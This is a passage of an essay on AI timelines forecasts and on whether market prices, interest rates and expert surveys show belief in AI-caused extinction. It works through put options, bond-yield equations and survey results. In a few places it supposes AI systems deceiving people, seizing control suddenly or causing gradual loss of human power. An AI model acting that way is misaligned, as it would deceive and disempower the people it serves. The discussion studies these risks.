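AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admitted a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticism. Partly because of the corrections, Lifland moved his median forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything.

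A new model from December 2025 predicted superintelligence in 2034 and had a similar weakness. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the independent AI evaluator METR, points out that the new model has 33 parameters. Changing one of them, which controls whether time horizons accelerate, could move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR offered a model with eight parameters. A simpler model is easier to dispute, although it may leave out something important.

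### The forecasts of late 2026

By April 2026 the forecasts were getting earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, U. They assume that U − 1 doubles every D months, so the time until an automated coder arrives is

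D × log₂((U at arrival − 1)/(U today − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today and 20 at arrival, with a doubling time of 5 months. Those estimates put arrival 21 months away, in about May 2028. A present speed-up of only 1.2 would move the date to 2029, and a doubling time of 3.5 months would move it to late 2027. These changes are much smaller than those the time-horizon model produced.

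All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people had chosen the numbers for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. A shared bias could lead all three methods to the same wrong answer, just as a shared cause could make all six steps happen.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance.

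Lifland and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But even in the most aggressive version of their model, more than 96% of simulated futures fall short of that estimate, so the forecast rests on the model's extreme runs. They couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

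METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to one report after ignoring months of similar statements from the companies.

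If the November forecasts made Carlsmith's first two steps certain and changed nothing else, his original estimate of doom would rise only from 5% to 10%. But he also argues that rapid progress leaves people less time to learn from failures. If that raised the fourth and fifth steps to 80% and 60%, the estimate would be 18%. Lifland worries that people might lose control within three to twelve months, while Mowshowitz considers a point of no return in 2027 realistic but unlikely. Their disagreement depends on what a superhuman researcher would do as well as on the dates.

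### Whether these are models

Both kinds of forecast have explicit assumptions, as Cowen asked. Carlsmith's readers can replace any of his six numbers, and titotal could find faults in *AI 2027*'s equations only because they were public.

Neither kind of forecast models how people respond to incentives. If a government taxed AI chips, companies in an economic model would buy fewer of them, and the modeller could work out what happened next. In Carlsmith's tree, someone would have to guess all six probabilities again. The AI Futures model includes more mechanisms, such as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but since August its forecasts have covered only what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but leaves out government policy and decisions like Anthropic's six-week delay.

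A defender of the MTAIR model replied to this sort of complaint in the comments on Martin and colleagues' article. Nobody has an equation for whether China will invade Taiwan, the defender argued, so governments run war games and ask experts. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but not whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb. For COVID, equations covered the spread of the virus, while forecasts of the public's response relied on looser social science. The defender concluded that a fair standard would require equations for the technical steps and expert judgment for the political ones.

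That is a reasonable standard for making policy, and Cowen's own worry about nuclear war relies on judgment too. But wars and coups have happened many times, so people can check how accurately experts have forecast them. Forecasting tournaments try to identify people with good judgment, but no one has a record of predicting AI takeovers.

Forecasters can at least build a track record on the earlier steps. In August the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that coding automation would dominate early 2026, and was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by the middle of the year, and it overestimated how prominent AI would be in public opinion. These results are good evidence that its forecasters understand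 how quickly AI is improving, but much weaker evidence about which of the two endings to expect, since the endings share the same story until they split.

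## What market prices say about AI doom

Economists often trust market prices more than published estimates of p(doom), because investors lose money when they are wrong and anyone can publish an estimate without that risk. If investors expected AI to kill everyone soon, they would buy different things, and some prices should change as a result. Cowen applies the same test to individuals. He thinks people who fear AI doom should be betting on a fall in the market, and suspects that most of them aren't because, deep down, they expect AI to turn out reasonably well.

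### The case for shorting the market

Shorting the market means holding something that gains value when share prices fall. Cowen has listed ten answers people give when he asks whether they have thought about doing so. He calls them "first-order wrong" because people use them to dismiss the question without much further thought. He allows that someone might find more sophisticated defences.

Six of the ten objections are fairly easy to answer. Some people say they shouldn't have to gamble, but Cowen points out that shorting the market is a hedge for someone who expects a disaster. Some say they don't know how to short, or that amateurs shouldn't try, but someone who buys a put can't lose more than its price. Others say they have already made money on the chipmaker Nvidia, that they could make far more by buying its shares than by shorting, or that they aren't buying shares at all, but they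 could still own a small hedge in any of these cases. Some ask whether the stock market predicted Hitler and the Second World War. If markets overlook disasters, protection against them should be cheap, which is a reason to buy some.

The other four answers are better. The world might end too suddenly for anyone to profit from betting on it, especially if the AI deceives people. Nobody knows when it would happen. Money is no use if everyone is about to die. And if the world doesn't end, things could be so good that a bet against the market would lose badly.

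In a 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen proposed a trade for people worried about AI doom. They would keep most of their money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far out of the money, meaning that they pay only if prices fall a long way. Such puts are cheap and usually expire worthless. Cowen argues that most bad AI scenarios include moments of great alarm when the holder could cash in, well before everyone dies. If nothing goes wrong, the holder has only bought insurance they didn't need. He doesn't accept long positions, such as owning Nvidia shares, as evidence of belief, because someone can be totally wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on them.

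### When a put would help

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but has a smaller chance of killing everyone. Chivers concludes that shorting would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen's mixture of shares and puts is a good reply to the first half of this, since the shares would gain from a boom and the puts could lose only what they cost. The second half is harder to answer. A put helps someone who fears AI doom only if all of these things happen:

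- Share prices crash before the catastrophe.
- They crash before the option expires.
- Whoever sold the option is able to pay, and does.
- Money still buys something the holder wants, such as safety or a chance to prevent the catastrophe.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on these conditions. Let R be what a put pays in a crash for each dollar spent on it, a the yearly chance of an ordinary crash, m the yearly hazard of AI doom, and w the fraction of doom scenarios that meet all four conditions. On average, a dollar spent on puts returns

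R × (a + m × w).

The following numbers are invented. If R is 50 and a is 1.2%, ordinary crashes return an average of 60 cents per dollar. If m is 3% and w is 10%, doom scenarios add only 15 cents, so the worrier loses a quarter of the money on average. The worrier would break even if w were about 27%. If every doom scenario began with a usable crash, each dollar would return an average of $2.10, and Cowen would be right that worriers are passing up an excellent trade.

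Two people who agree that the hazard is 3% can therefore disagree about the puts. In a sudden takeover, w is close to zero. It may also be low in a gradual loss of control, because companies run by AI could keep trading profitably with each other, and share prices could rise while people lost power. Cowen's trade suits scenarios like the one in Carlsmith's probability tree, where AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage before humans permanently lose control.

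The calculation is a little unfair to Cowen. AI disasters short of doom would also pay out, and might be more common. People also buy house insurance, even though on average they get back less than they pay, because they would badly need the money after a fire.

Most options expire within a few years, so somebody who expects trouble between 4 and 20 years from now has to keep buying new ones. At $7,500 a year, that is $150,000 over 20 years. Funds that hold futures on market volatility, a measure of how much investors expect prices to swing, have a similar problem because renewing the contracts costs money in calm years. One such fund lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years, and when COVID arrived, it recovered only to its price of three and a half years earlier. Nobody seems to sell a cheap hedge that lasts for decades and pays out in any AI crisis.

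### Worriers who bet on a boom

Many people who worry about AI do invest according to their beliefs. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) recalls that most of the investment advice he has received from safety advocates was bullish. He profited from their advice to buy Nvidia, and would also have profited from their advice to take a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in shares, which he didn't follow. Safety advocates think AI will be enormously powerful and might therefore kill everyone, but an investor can profit only from the first belief. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble.

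Some people Yglesias knows recommend out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay only if the market rises sharply. These options expire worthless if the boom doesn't come, unlike the easy long positions that Cowen dismisses. Buyers are risking money on rapid AI progress, though not on extinction. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for the safety advocates that investors can't tell them apart from the optimists.

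For the same reason, not buying puts is weak evidence that a worrier is insincere. Suppose 10% of sincere worriers and 2% of insincere ones would buy them. An observer who thinks a worrier is equally likely to be either should lower the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 48% after learning that this person owns no puts.

### Why doom and boom both raise interest rates

Interest rates are a better indicator of whether people fear extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if enough people expected AI to cause either extinction or rapid economic growth, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates.

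The size of the effect follows from the quantities in the planner's models. Suppose someone who consumes c can lend a dollar for a year at a real interest rate of r. Giving up the dollar costs them c^(−θ) in utility. By next year their consumption will have grown by g, so each extra dollar will be worth (c(1 + g))^(−θ). They get back 1 + r dollars, but they have only a 1 − m chance of being alive to spend them, and they discount next year's wellbeing by 1 + ρ. They are indifferent about lending when

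c^(−θ) = (1 + r) × (1 − m) × (c(1 + g))^(−θ) / (1 + ρ).

Dividing both sides by c^(−θ) and rearranging gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ / (1 − m).

When all the rates are small, this is close to

r = ρ + m + θg.

An extinction risk of 3% a year, or about 45% over 20 years, therefore adds three percentage points to the real interest rate. The next table shows how much other beliefs about this risk would add to the rate if all savers shared them.

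| Chance of extinction | Within | Points added to the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 0.1 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1 |
| 45% | 20 years | 3 |
| 95% | 20 years | 15 |

Growth could have an even larger effect. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, Chow and colleagues calculate that growth of 1% implies a real rate of 2%, while growth of 30% implies 31%. After 20 years of 30% growth, people would be 190 times richer, and an extra dollar would be worth about half a percent of what it is worth to them today. A 20-year bond would therefore be worth almost as little to its owner after such a boom as after an extinction. An economist couldn't tell from a very high long-term rate which of the two investors expected, but a low rate is evidence that they expect neither.

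The growth half of the argument has several exceptions. People save more when they are unsure how rich they will be, so if AI makes the future more uncertain, rates could fall even though expected growth rises. People who care only about being richer than their neighbours wouldn't save less just because they expected everyone to get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues discuss the related possibility that growth brings new goods, which would keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. For example, if AI invented a treatment that added decades to life, people might save more to afford it. In the last two cases, fear of extinction would still raise rates.

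### How strong the link is

Chow and colleagues test the growth half of the argument using about 30 years of long-term professional forecasts for 89 countries. They compare changes in expected growth over the next ten years with changes in ten-year real interest rates. On average, when forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point, which is equivalent to a θ of about one half.

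Extrapolating to expected growth of 30% instead of 2% implies that real rates would rise by about 14 percentage points, an unmistakable change. Cowen's forecast of 2.5% growth would add only about a quarter of a point. But no country in the data had expected growth near 30%, and expected growth explains at most 27% of the variation in real rates in any of the paper's tests, and under 10% in most. The 2023 draft also lacked a study of patent announcements, still in progress, that was meant to show that higher expected growth causes rates to rise.

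Nobody has comparable data on extinction, so Chow and colleagues review research on people who learn that they will live longer, or die sooner, than they expected. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment led people to save more and spend more on education. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which often kills in late middle age, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People facing these personal risks may still save for their children, so fear of extinction should reduce saving even more.

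People might not react to a shared danger in this way, though. Someone who feared AI doom could decide to save for the future in which people survive, just as card players in a losing position sometimes plan as if the one card that could save them will come up, since nothing they do matters otherwise. The equation accounts for survival by giving it a weight of 1 − m, but a person who ignored the possibility of doom entirely would go on saving as before.

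### Real interest rates up to late 2026

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first proposed the test in January 2023, real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen a lot since then. The ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026) puts it at 2.78% on 23 November 2026, about one point higher than a year earlier, and the 30-year rate at 3.19%. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that an auction of ten-year inflation-linked bonds on 19 November produced a real yield of 2.903%, up from 2.438% in July and the highest at any such auction since July 2002. But the ten-year rate was 4.41% in January 2000, when few investors were worried about extinction.

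Investors have several explanations for rising bond yields that don't involve extinction. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. The American government was also borrowing about 6% of GDP, the economy was growing well, and markets expected central banks to raise rates. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks the rise in yields may partly reflect hopes of an AI productivity boom, according to *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026). Cowen himself once predicted that AI would push real rates up for a long time, although the conventional wisdom was that they fall as countries grow richer.

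Robin Brooks, an economist who writes about bond markets, finds in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026) that data on American saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit as the cause of higher long-term yields. In early November, AI shares fell sharply as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. If AI had been driving yields up, yields should have fallen too, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) finds that they barely moved. One week is a small sample, but this is better evidence than the fact that AI spending and yields have risen together.

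Sixteen days after Coxon's resignation post, the ordinary 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2004. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) attributes this to fear of inflation after a strong report on the economy, though the rise could also be read as fear of extinction.

The equation can't identify what caused the rise, because it has one measured rate and at least three unknowns. With a 30-year rate of 3.19% and θ at 1, the hazard is about 0.2% a year if ρ is 1% and investors expect growth of 2%. That is a 6% chance of extinction over 30 years. If ρ is zero and they expect growth of 1%, the hazard is about 2.2% a year, and the 30-year chance is nearly one half. Accounting for government borrowing would lower both estimates, and accounting for precautionary saving would raise them.

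The test is better at ruling out extreme beliefs than moderate ones. Halperin said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that real rates were nothing like what they would be if markets believed what people in San Francisco believe. The 30-year rate was then 2.75%. He thought growth of 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates, but growth of 30% would be obvious. Investors who lend for 30 years at about 3% can't generally share Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, but they could easily share Hubinger's 10% estimate, which adds only one percentage point to the rate.

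### Bond yields around model releases

A sudden change in yields is easier to interpret than their level, because deficits and savers' patience, which also affect yields, rarely change in a week. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how American bond yields change when AI companies release new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a model. If a better model makes an economic boom or human extinction seem more likely, yields should rise.

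Yields fall instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasts at least six weeks. To separate good news about AI progress from bad, Andrews and Farboodi use predictions on the site Metaculus of when general AI will arrive. The predicted date moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. The drop in yields is concentrated around the 17 that seemed to bring AI closer.

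There are two ways to explain this with the equation. With θ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs more money) by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither explanation fits well with the expectation that better AI will make the future more extreme. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), commenting on the first version of the paper, answered the title's question with "No".

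Andrews and Farboodi read their own results differently. They think investors take transformative AI seriously, since releases move the price of bonds not directly related to AI. They mention several reasons yields might fall even if investors expect more growth. The gains from AI could go to rich people who save most of their income, or the people who buy safe bonds could expect to lose out to those who own shares. A third possibility, which Howard Kung and James Paron explore in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth would help the government repay its debts, making its bonds safer.

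In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that yields fall when a company releases a closed model, which it keeps on its own computers, but rise after the release of open models, which anyone can download and run. This could be because the owners of closed models keep more of the gains, but nobody has shown that.

The statistical evidence is only suggestive. Andrews and Farboodi check how often randomly chosen dates would produce such large changes, allowing for the fact that they test many kinds of bond. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, this happens about 4% of the time by one method and 8% by another. For 30 days on either side, it happens 13% and 15% of the time. Releases have also come so close together that the average trading day falls within the longer window of about two of them. The ten-year real rate was slightly higher at the end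 of the three-year period than at the start, whereas 30 releases that each permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points would have lowered them by three points. Either the effect wears off or something else pushed rates up by about as much.

### Competition for future wealth

Expectations about who will own AI can also move interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over all work. When it does, the income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI, in proportion to their wealth at that point, so each household tries to build up wealth beforehand. Lenders give up capital that would have earned them a larger share of the AI, so they demand a high interest rate. Because every household saves more, none ends up with a larger share.

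The table shows real interest rates in the first year of the model. Maresca takes the probability of AI arriving in each year from either the forecaster Ajeya Cotra or Metaculus.

| Forecast | Competition for AI wealth | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.3% | 12.5% |

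The actual 30-year rate of about 3.2% is far below every 30-year rate in the table. Under this model, investors either expect AI much later than the forecasters do or don't expect it to raise growth to 30%. But households in the model save about 80% of their income, which Maresca admits is extreme.

A later model of his gives the opposite result. As Blockworks describes it, the safe interest rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi cite a mechanism from his work that could explain this. If AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, those who rely on safe bonds may expect to become poorer even during a boom, and so save more. Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against a boom than the simple equation implies, because it assumes everyone shares in the growth.

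### Why share prices can't separate the views

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, has answered Cowen by valuing the stock market. Analysts value a company by adding up its future profits, giving less weight to distant ones. Shapira does the same while allowing for doom. He calculates that shares should cost about 20 times next year's earnings, which is roughly the current price of the S&P 500. By his figures, fearing doom is no reason to think shares are overpriced.

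A standard formula shows how this can happen. If companies pay out all their earnings, and earnings grow at g for as long as humanity survives, then

price/earnings = 1/(r + m − g).

Here r is the return that investors would require from shares if there were no risk of extinction, set at 7% in the table. The last column shows the real interest rate that would result if everybody held the same beliefs, calculated from the earlier equation with ρ at 1% and θ at 1.

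| Growth | Hazard | Price/earnings | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 20 | 3% |
| 4% | 2% | 20 | 7% |
| 6% | 4% | 20 | 11% |

Someone who expects rapid growth and puts the chance of extinction within 20 years at more than half would pay the same for shares as someone who expects ordinary growth and no danger, because the faster growth exactly offsets the higher chance of losing everything. So Cowen can't infer that nobody believes in doom because share prices are ordinary or because people who worry about doom are willing to pay them.

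Interest rates do distinguish the three sets of beliefs, because growth and hazard both push rates up. Shapira seems to accept that this is the weak point of his case, since the episode's outline calls his section on interest rates "Where Cowen Has Me".

The table also keeps r at 7% however fast people expect the economy to grow, which is reasonable only if the people expecting faster growth are a minority. If everybody expected it, they would save less and require a higher return from shares. With θ at 1, r would rise by exactly as much as g, so growth would cancel out of the formula and only the hazard would matter. The price/earnings ratios in the three rows would then be 20, 14 and 11. Shapira's calculation can therefore justify a few worried investors owning shares in a market that disagrees with them, but it isn't evidence that the market is worried too.

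Chow and colleagues give other reasons not to rely on share prices. The company that builds transformative AI may not be publicly listed, or a government might seize it. Corporate investment is another possible source of evidence. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expect about twice that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match, so the spending is good evidence that their managers expect a boom. It isn't evidence about whether they expect doom, because bankruptcy wouldn't matter to them if humanity were extinct.

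### Whether markets can price extinction at all

Any asset is worthless once nobody is left to own it. Andrews and Farboodi show that this limits what investors' choices between assets can reveal about the chance of extinction. If two assets pay out on the same date, that chance lowers both prices by the same proportion. Suppose one would be worth $100 today and the other $50 if humanity were certain to survive until then. A 20% chance of extinction before that date cuts them to $80 and $40, so the first still costs twice as much as the second.

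Comparing the price of a put with that of a bond that pays on the same date can show how much investors fear a crash they would survive, but not how much they fear extinction. The chance of extinction affects only the choice between money now and money later. That choice sets the interest rate, which also reflects growth, patience and government borrowing, so the effect of extinction risk is hard to isolate.

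Markets can price disasters that leave survivors. Chow and colleagues cite a study of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, which found that shares of American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles fell further than others. Investors could expect some companies to outlast the rest, and relative share prices reflected this. Another study of the crisis concluded that investors thought nuclear weapons were very unlikely to be used. They were right, but they would have had little to gain by betting on a war that killed them.

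That lack of reward makes extinction harder to price than other risks. A trader who discovers that a company is hiding losses can bet against its shares and collect when the truth emerges, but nobody can collect after an extinction. Someone who expects one could instead borrow money and spend it now. A $100 loan at a real rate of 3% grows to about $181 over 20 years. If there is a 45% chance that nobody will be alive to repay it, the expected repayment is about $100, so the borrower gains almost nothing. Someone 90% sure of extinction would expect to repay only $18, but banks limit how much anyone can borrow, and the borrower would be in serious trouble if the world survived.

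A trader could also bet that other people will become more afraid. If investors began to expect doom, they would sell long-term bonds, yields would rise, and anyone who had shorted those bonds would make money. But the trader benefits only if this happens early enough to spend the winnings. Low real rates are therefore reasonable evidence that most investors don't expect extinction soon, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because anyone who correctly expected extinction would have little chance of making money from it.

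## What economists and forecasters say when asked

Nobody can profit from correctly predicting extinction, so researchers usually have to ask people whether they expect it. Surveys can cover events that no price reflects, but respondents have no money at stake, and the results depend on who replies and how the researcher words the question.

The most detailed survey of economists, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about the economy. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The team included Tetlock, as well as Halperin and Trammell, who have each modelled extinction risk. Respondents took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

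### Three speeds of progress

Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work, runs a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that can fix the plumbing in any home.

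On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. AI experts gave the rapid scenario 16%, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for American growth in 2045–2049 and for the labour force and wealth in 2050.

| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth after rapid progress | Adults in the labour force after rapid progress | Wealth of the richest tenth after rapid progress |
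|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 58% | 80% |

Growth averaged 2.4% over the five years to the start of 2025, when 62.6% of adults were in the labour force. The richest tenth owned 71% of wealth in 2023. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects growth a little below that of the long boom after the Second World War, and wealth as concentrated as it was in 1939. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the expected fall in the labour force, about 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists mostly explained their modest growth forecasts by bottlenecks and slow adoption. They were also very unsure, with the median economist's 80% range for growth after rapid progress running from 1% to 7%.

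The sample is weaker than its size suggests. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, calls the economists "leading", but only two of the 69 came from the researchers' own list of well-known economists, and 63% had never published in any of the top five journals. The respondents were also younger and more European than the economists invited. To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave some economists up to 13 times as much weight as others. Without the weights, the forecasts for 2050 after rapid AI progress would be growth of 4% and labour force participation of 58%. Respondents also saw a chart of past growth as they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts towards past rates.

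### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Two economists might forecast different growth because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, or because they disagree about what capable AI would do. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, argued in 2025 that the main disagreement was about the speed. Karger and colleagues find the opposite, using a standard rule for dividing up variance, a measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is. If Y is growth, then

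Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | scenario)] + Var(E[Y | scenario]).

The first term is the spread that would remain if everyone knew which scenario had come true. The second is the spread that comes from average growth differing between scenarios. Karger and colleagues then split each term into forecasters' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2050, the shares are:

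| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 19.4% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% |

The median forecasts show why the last figure is so small. Economists expect 2050 growth of 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.8% if it is moderate and 3.5% if it is rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.6%. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and reducing the other two probabilities in proportion, gives only 3.0%, so an economist could come to expect much faster AI progress and still hardly change their growth forecast.

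Part of the result may come from how Karger and colleagues defined the scenarios. The rapid-progress scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent might imagine AI that barely qualifies and another a superintelligence. If they then forecast growth of 3% and 20%, the method counts this as a disagreement about economics, even though they imagined different AI. Karger and colleagues accept that this could happen but think it mattered little, because the written explanations suggest that respondents understood the scenarios similarly. I am less confident about applying the result to doom, which may depend on AI far beyond the threshold for rapid progress.

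### Where extinction could show up

Karger and colleagues did not ask how likely extinction was, but they told respondents to enter growth of −100% if they thought "human economic activity ceases". Respondents gave a best guess for growth, a level they thought it had a 10% chance of falling below, and a level they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Extinction would therefore appear only in the answers of people who thought it at least 10% likely by 2050, so someone who put it at 9% could give the same answers as someone who put it at zero.

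At least three quarters of the economists were below that line, even when they assumed rapid progress, and so were at least three quarters of the AI experts and superforecasters. This is good evidence that most of them don't share Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. But they could easily think the risk is 5%, which is slightly more than Jones's planner would accept in exchange for 10% growth when θ is 2.

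A few respondents did enter −100%. One economist put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more, and entered growth of 20% as the best case. A superforecaster thought AGI more likely than not by 2050, with a 40% chance of extinction if it arrived, which implies a more than 20% chance of extinction overall. Another economist had a similar disaster in mind, a loss of control that might destroy most of civilisation, but wrote that it would reduce growth to zero.

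The best guesses are even less informative about extinction. A person can forecast growth of 2.5% and a 9% chance that everyone dies without contradiction, because the best guess is a median and a 9% risk barely changes it.

The economists' answers on policy are weak evidence of how worried they were. Karger and colleagues asked about six policies, none aimed at preventing a catastrophe. Among economists, 72% supported retraining, the most popular option, and 56% supported a "Manhattan Project for AI". Only 14% supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. The Manhattan Project would spend about $120 billion a year of public money on making AI more capable, which is more than the sum Jones calls easy to justify for making it safe. People who thought extinction likely would probably not have supported it, although Karger and colleagues did not ask the economists to consider the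 danger.

### What AI researchers say

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of human-level AI would be extremely bad (the survey's example was extinction).

Grace and colleagues also put more specific questions to separate groups. The median answer was 5% when they asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% when they asked for the chance that *people's inability to control AI* would do so. The second question covers only some of the ways AI could cause this outcome, so its answer should be no higher than the first. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

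Their questions about timing had the same problem. The median forecast was that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047 but couldn't fully automate every occupation until 2116. A job is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. If rewording a question can move a forecast by 69 years, a median of 5% shouldn't be treated as a precise measurement.

The average answers to the extinction questions were between 14% and 19%, far above the medians, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. For example, if 60 people put the risk at 0.4% and 40 put it at 12%, the median is 0.4% but the average is about 5%. A planner who thought each person equally likely to be right should use the average.

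Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and it is unclear whether worried or unworried people were more likely to reply. Those who replied know how AI systems work, but they aren't necessarily experts on how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous one.

### The tournament

Karger, Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people would agree if they had time to argue. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded accurate short-range forecasts and persuasive explanations. For distant events, which they couldn't score in time, they rewarded participants for predicting the others' forecasts.

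The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, the figure Growiec and Prettner use. The median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

The AI experts' 3%, spread evenly over the period, is a hazard rate of about 0.04% a year, compared with about 1% for Hubinger. But the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so a permanent loss of control that most people survived wouldn't count. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

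The experts weren't a random sample either. About four in ten had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with fewer than one in ten superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it. This makes the experts' median a poor guide to what a typical AI researcher would conclude after the same amount of thought, though it doesn't make them wrong.

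Wording had an even larger effect on the public's answers. In a related survey, people put the risk of extinction at a few percent when asked for a percentage. When researchers asked for odds instead, and listed some rare events for comparison, the median estimate fell below one in a million. Most people have little feel for small probabilities, so an untrained respondent's 2% may mean only that extinction seems unlikely but possible.

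### Why the two sides stayed apart

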